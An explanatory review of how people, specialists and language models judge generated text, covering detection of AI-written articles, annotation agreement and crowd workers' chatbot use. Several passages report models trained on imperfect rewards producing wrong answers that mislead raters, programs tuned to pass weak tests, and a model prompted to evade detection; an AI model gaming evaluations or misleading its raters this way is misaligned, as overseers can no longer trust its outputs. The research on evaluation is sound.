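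Written scoring criteria can limit how far good prose makes up for an error. When Stiennon and colleagues had raters score accuracy from 1 to 7, a summary that added even a small detail not in the post could get at most 5. They used these scores to evaluate the finished models, but the training choices followed the looser list, which ranked accuracy third. A rule like this works best for faults that a rater can check against a source. In Liang and colleagues' study of misleading sales talk, raters agreed little when they judged replies for faults such as empty rhetoric or misleading half-truths, with an alpha of only 0.03 to 0.18.

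Another proposal is to have a language model write a critique of each answer to show raters where to look. Wen and colleagues point out that most such methods had not been tested on subtle errors that mislead people, the kind raters most need help with.

### Answers a computer can check

For some tasks, developers can reward correctness directly instead of relying on raters' judgment. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way, counting a program as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. Correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often than those from models trained on imperfect rewards. The training method was the same, so this is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the difference.

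An incomplete automatic check can fail in much the same way as a hurried rater. Training on the two easiest tests produced programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Ordinary prose seldom has even a partial test of this kind, because someone would first have to list the true facts.

### What a developer reports in 2026

Crowd workers' choices still contribute to the training of leading chatbots. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage on these workers covers fair pay and working conditions, but not how many there are, what training they get or how much their choices affect training of the models. Stiennon and colleagues published far more about their raters in 2020.

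Training can also draw on standards other than rater preferences. According to Anthropic, the later stages of training aim at behaviour that fits the values in a written "constitution" for the model. The company also measures factual errors separately from what people like. When asked questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 answered more often, rather than declining, than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. A test with known answers shows this change, which a rater comparing two confident replies could easily miss.

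Human preference matters most when no answer key can settle which response is better, as with two wedding speeches. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample of requests from OpenAI's customers in 2022, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas, while about 18% were questions or classification tasks of the kind standard tests cover. But many open-ended requests also involve some facts, such as the train times in a travel plan, and a developer could reward the accuracy of those facts separately, as Wu and colleagues did.

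## 2023–2026: experienced readers, specialists and language models as judges

Recent models make few grammar mistakes and write little outright nonsense, so most of their remaining faults are the kind that crowd workers already missed in older text. Researchers have therefore tried other judges, including people who edit chatbot text for a living, academics, and language models.

### Five readers who were wrong about one article in 300

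Clark and colleagues' crowd workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, and most people still do no better than chance with newer models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, looked for people who do better. They took 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications and had models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. Readers hired through Upwork decided whether a person or an AI had written each article, highlighted clues and explained their answer in a paragraph. They earned $2 an article and completed about 8 to 12 an hour.

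Nine people read the first 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Four used chatbots only for tasks other than writing, or not at all. They labelled 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, mostly editors and writers, used chatbots for writing every day or every week. They labelled 93% of GPT-4o's articles as AI and 3% of the human ones.

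These five then read four more batches of 60. The averages below are calculated from their individual results.

| Who wrote the AI articles | AI articles caught: average reader | AI articles caught: majority of five | Human articles wrongly flagged: average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 100% | 4% |
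| o1-pro | 79% | 97% | 3% |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 74% | 100% | 7% |

The majority vote never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated. Voting worked well because the five readers paid attention to different things and made different mistakes. One reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only 5 of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of its 30 disguised ones. The other four readers' votes compensated for these misses.

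Russell and colleagues attribute the skill to frequent use of chatbots for writing, but frequent use alone was not enough. After one reader did very well in a pilot, they recruited ten more people who edited or wrote professionally and often used chatbots. These recruits first judged five articles that had fooled most of the pilot readers. Five people passed, and four of those later got at least 90% of the full batch right. The other six were not accurate enough to join the study, though some might have done better on easier articles. The first row of the table also partly reflects this selection, since the readers had qualified on those articles, so the later rows are a fairer test.

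The skill may not carry over to fiction. In a pilot with short stories, the best reader flagged 97% of the generated stories but also 93% of the human ones. (The second figure may be mislabelled, because the same column would make the other four readers worse than a coin toss.)

### Experienced readers mostly went by style

Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the five readers' explanations by the clues they mentioned. An explanation could mention several.

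| Clue | Share of explanations | What readers associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Words such as "vibrant" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Hardly any mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, unsurprising writing |
| Quotations | 22% | Every expert speaks in the same way |
| Names and titles | 12% | People called Emily or Sarah |
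| Factual accuracy | 7% | A "quad axel" described as a kind of backflip |

The four inexperienced readers also relied on style, but they misunderstood how models write. They treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and thought people were more likely than models to write grammatical sentences. The experienced readers knew that models were more likely to write grammatically, and they knew which words models overused.

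Some of the readers' clues did concern content. A person named Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. A reader who noticed this had good reason to doubt that the person existed, but could notice it without checking any facts.

The majority misjudged only one article, o1-pro's report on the search for a hidden planet in the outer solar system. It quotes several named astronomers, but o1-pro presumably made up the quotes, because its instructions supplied only details such as the headline and the intended length. The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too little to object to in either, and thought a human had written the article.

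Russell and colleagues did not study whether the readers could catch false statements. The readers would have suspected an accurate article in GPT-4o's usual style but might not have suspected a false one written in a newspaper's style. Their skill is useful to a teacher or an editor who needs to know who wrote something, but it does not replace fact-checking.

### Practice and incentives

People can get better at recognising machine text, at least when they have a reason to. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had university students play RoFT, the game of finding where a machine took over from a human writer. The machine text came from GPT-2 and another model of about the same age. Players saw up to ten sentences, one at a time. They earned five points for stopping at the first machine-written sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing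 for stopping too early.

Some students discovered that they could earn points by always waiting for the last sentence, and the researchers removed those answers. In the 21,646 answers left after this and other filtering, players identified the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

One group of students received course credit for playing for half an hour, whatever their score, and did not improve with practice. The other group received a detailed guide to spotting generated text and credit in proportion to their points. Full credit took 500 points, or about 240 rounds at the average score. This group improved, with a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score. Because the same students had both the guide and the incentive, the experiment can't separate their effects. Of the exit survey answers, having read the guide best predicted a student's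 score in the game, but keener students were probably also more likely to read it.

Dugan and colleagues also included some news passages that switched to a completely different article partway through. They expected the switch to be trivial to spot, but players averaged 2.75 points out of 5, compared with 2.08 overall and 1.31 for random guessing. Anyone following the story should have noticed the change. Some players may have been looking for clumsy wording instead, and there was none because both articles were real.

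Recipes were easier than news or stories. Players cited a violation of common sense in 26% of cases with recipes, compared with 10% with news and stories. A recipe lists its ingredients first, so a reader can see when a step calls for cream that isn't on the list. As with the short restaurant descriptions in *RankME*, people judged by content much more readily when the facts they needed were in front of them.

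### Academics who preferred long answers

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined how educated readers judge the content of chatbot answers. The participants were the six researchers themselves, who work on communication technology. One of them collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat and removed the chatbots' names. Three others evaluated the answers, and the remaining two rated them too before analysing their colleagues' evaluations.

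The first round had ten questions about real events, and the evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5 on a long list of criteria. The second had seven everyday questions, on topics such as train times and refunds. The third had six questions designed to mislead the chatbots, several of them about things that did not exist. In that round, the evaluators only had to say whether an answer contained errors and describe any they found. The three rounds produced 92 answers.

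The evaluators tended to reward length, formal structure and the number of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links did not work. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer as "too brief". One question came from someone who hoped to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could travel only in mid-May. Le Chat recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information like this. They also confused the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when their comments were about its depth.

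The study had only three evaluators and did not count the errors they caught, so it offers observations rather than a measurement. The two analysts decided what counted as a missed error, and some of their decisions are debatable. Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed things UNESCO had done in the field. The analysts considered the list misleading and faulted the evaluators for accepting it, but many users would find it helpful. Oliveira and colleagues also conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, but the questions and forms changed in every round, so it is hard to know what caused any change in behaviour.

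Still, these academics knew the purpose of the experiment, and long answers impressed them anyway. They were trained in communication technology, but the questions were about bus refunds, health policy and the Olympics. The specialists in Xu and colleagues' study judged questions in their own fields. Academics working outside their field may have little advantage over careful crowd workers.

### Language models that mark errors

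A language model can compare a text with its source for a fraction of a cent and, unlike a crowd worker, has no financial incentive to hurry. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on three span annotation tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now well behind the best.

In the first task, annotators marked errors in short texts that language models had written from data about weather, phones and football matches. In the second, they marked errors in translations from English into nine languages. In the third, they marked propaganda techniques in news articles, choosing from 18 types, such as appeals to fear.

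The table uses a measure called gamma, which works like alpha but also allows for marks that only partly overlap. Gamma is 1 when two annotators mark the same words with the same labels.

| Task | Human annotators | Best model and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in texts written from data | Screened Prolific workers | 0.27 (o3-mini) | About the same or lower |
| Errors in translations | Professional translators | 0.13 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | No comparable figure |
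| Propaganda techniques | Experts | 0.20 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 0.31 |

(For propaganda, the article's text gives the best model's score as 0.16, while its detailed results have 0.20. Both are well below the experts' agreement with each other.)

The best models matched human annotators only when those annotators were crowd workers. These workers had passed a test that 180 of the 230 applicants failed. Careful annotators did better but were far from unanimous. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts, their average agreement (gamma) was 0.40.

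Kasner and colleagues then judged samples of the marks without seeing which model had made them. For the texts written from data, they considered 48% of the models' marks and 45% of the crowd workers' marks fully correct. The figure was 61% for the three models that reason before answering and 35% for the other three (calculated from the published counts). The researchers sampled equal numbers of marks from each error type for each model, which gives rare types extra weight, so these figures are not ordinary precision. Each model's figure is based on only 18 marks.

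The models' correct marks overlapped with the crowd workers' marks by only 24%, or 51% when the error type did not have to match. The workers had therefore missed or labelled differently many of the errors that the models correctly identified. A perfect model would also have agreed poorly with these workers, so low agreement with a crowd is weak evidence that a model is wrong.

Some models also marked errors too often. Llama 3.3 marked errors in 94% of the translations, while professional translators marked them in 34%. Models flagged harmless rounding as misleading and sometimes wrongly marked figures as missing from the data. The crowd workers who judged trivago's hotel descriptions made the same kind of mistake when they could not find a fact quickly.

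The price difference is enormous. The crowd's marks cost about $500 per thousand texts, and o3-mini's cost $3.60.

Models also compare well with crowd workers at other kinds of labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with 165 American crowd workers on text-labelling tasks from published papers. The models agreed with the original human annotators about as much as those annotators agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with them less. The comparison may favour the models somewhat, because half of the texts in the crowd experiment were ones on which the models had agreed most. The tasks also involved sorting texts into categories rather than judging their quality.

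Some researchers now use models as the main judges of generated text. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to count the errors in texts written from data, and validated the results with human annotation. They also measured how much of the data each text covered, because a system can avoid errors by writing very little. They cite earlier work on the same kinds of data in which small models wrote generally fluent texts, but 76% to 86% of the texts contained at least one error of fact or meaning.

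### Whether model judges prefer polish too

There is some evidence that model judges, like crowd workers, overrate well-written text. In Wu and Aji's experiment, for example, GPT-4 penalized bad grammar more harshly than major factual errors. If model judges do share this bias, replacing crowd workers with them would make evaluation cheaper without correcting it.

Russell and colleagues found another sign of reliance on surface form when they gave GPT-4o a guidebook to the clues their experienced readers used. With step-by-step reasoning, it detected 87% of o1-pro's ordinary articles but only 3% of those o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid the same clues. Four of the five human readers still detected at least 87% of the disguised articles. They noticed things the guidebook had not covered, such as articles giving everyone a title like "Dr."

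But GPT-4 also penalized false statements heavily. By Wu and Aji's ratings, it would prefer a short correct answer to a long one with major errors about four times in five, unlike the crowd. In Zhang and colleagues' summarization study, its scores were closer to the experts' than the selected crowd workers' were.

The way a question is asked probably affects models' judgments, as it does people's. A model that has to choose the better of two answers can be swayed by length or tone, while one that has the source data and must quote each faulty phrase and give a reason is less able to rely on a general impression. Kasner and colleagues did not vary how well the texts were written, so they can't say whether their models overlooked more errors in well-written texts. Most of this evidence concerns models from 2023 and 2024, so a researcher who wants to use a current model as a judge should first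 test it on texts with known errors.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

It has also become harder to tell human judges from model judges, because some crowd workers give their tasks to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first well-known estimate of how many do this, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize medical abstracts. They ran the 46 resulting summaries through a detector trained on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on human summaries written before ChatGPT existed. The detector classified between 33% and 46% as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The study is probably the source of the 46% figure that news reports about Mechanical Turk still repeat.

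In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then used the same task on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave workers on both platforms a survey about drones and privacy. They looked for signs of model use, such as pasted text, and counted anyone who seemed to have used a model for at least one written answer.

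| Study | Platform and date | Participants | Estimated use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 44 | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | 168 | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | 49 | over 80% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | 50 | under 10% |

The fall on Prolific may be real, or it may reflect the change from a tedious summary task to a short survey. The figure of under 10% also comes from only 50 people, so it represents at most four of them. None of these studies could confirm who had used a chatbot, and checking for pasted text misses anyone who retypes an answer. Mechanical Turk has since closed, but its workers may have moved to other platforms.

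Asking workers not to use a language model reduces use somewhat. In a second experiment with 720 Prolific workers, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated use at 28% with no restrictions. It fell to 16% when they asked workers directly not to use a model and also either disabled copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Only 11 of the 31 workers who had left strong evidence of using a model, such as an impossibly fast answer or text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

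The machine-written summaries were more alike than the human ones, but they kept more of the important terms from the abstract (40% against 31%). Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of those terms, even in summaries that the detector classified as human. A researcher who only wants good summaries may therefore get worse ones by forbidding chatbots, but chatbot use is a more serious problem for a researcher who wants to know what people think.

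All of these studies measured writing, and nobody in them rated generated text. A worker can just as easily paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better, and the result then counts as a human preference. To see what this could do to a study, suppose that a share s of workers submit the same chatbot's choice between two answers, while the rest click at random. If the chatbot picks each side equally often, two workers agree for certain when both used it and half the time otherwise:

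agreement = s² + (1 − s²)/2

Chance agreement is 50%, so alpha is s². If 30% of workers use the chatbot, alpha is 0.09. If 80% do, it is 0.64, which many researchers would consider respectable for a subjective rating, even though no person has judged anything. A researcher who used the ratings from the 80% case to test the same chatbot as a judge would find that it matched the "human" answers 90% of the time.

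Ratings that crowd workers get from a language model might still be more accurate than those of workers who skim, given how the models compared with crowd workers at marking errors. But the researcher would pay crowd rates for answers a model could supply for almost nothing, and would report them as human judgments. A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings would be training it on another model's preferences.

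Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen answers they believed came from a model, 57% had excluded such answers and 14% had kept some without any special treatment. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Nine of the 155 researchers who filled in the survey said they had used generative AI to do so. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. But writing style and keystrokes reveal little when workers answer by clicking one of two buttons, so researchers who collect only preferences have little to examine except the time each worker took.
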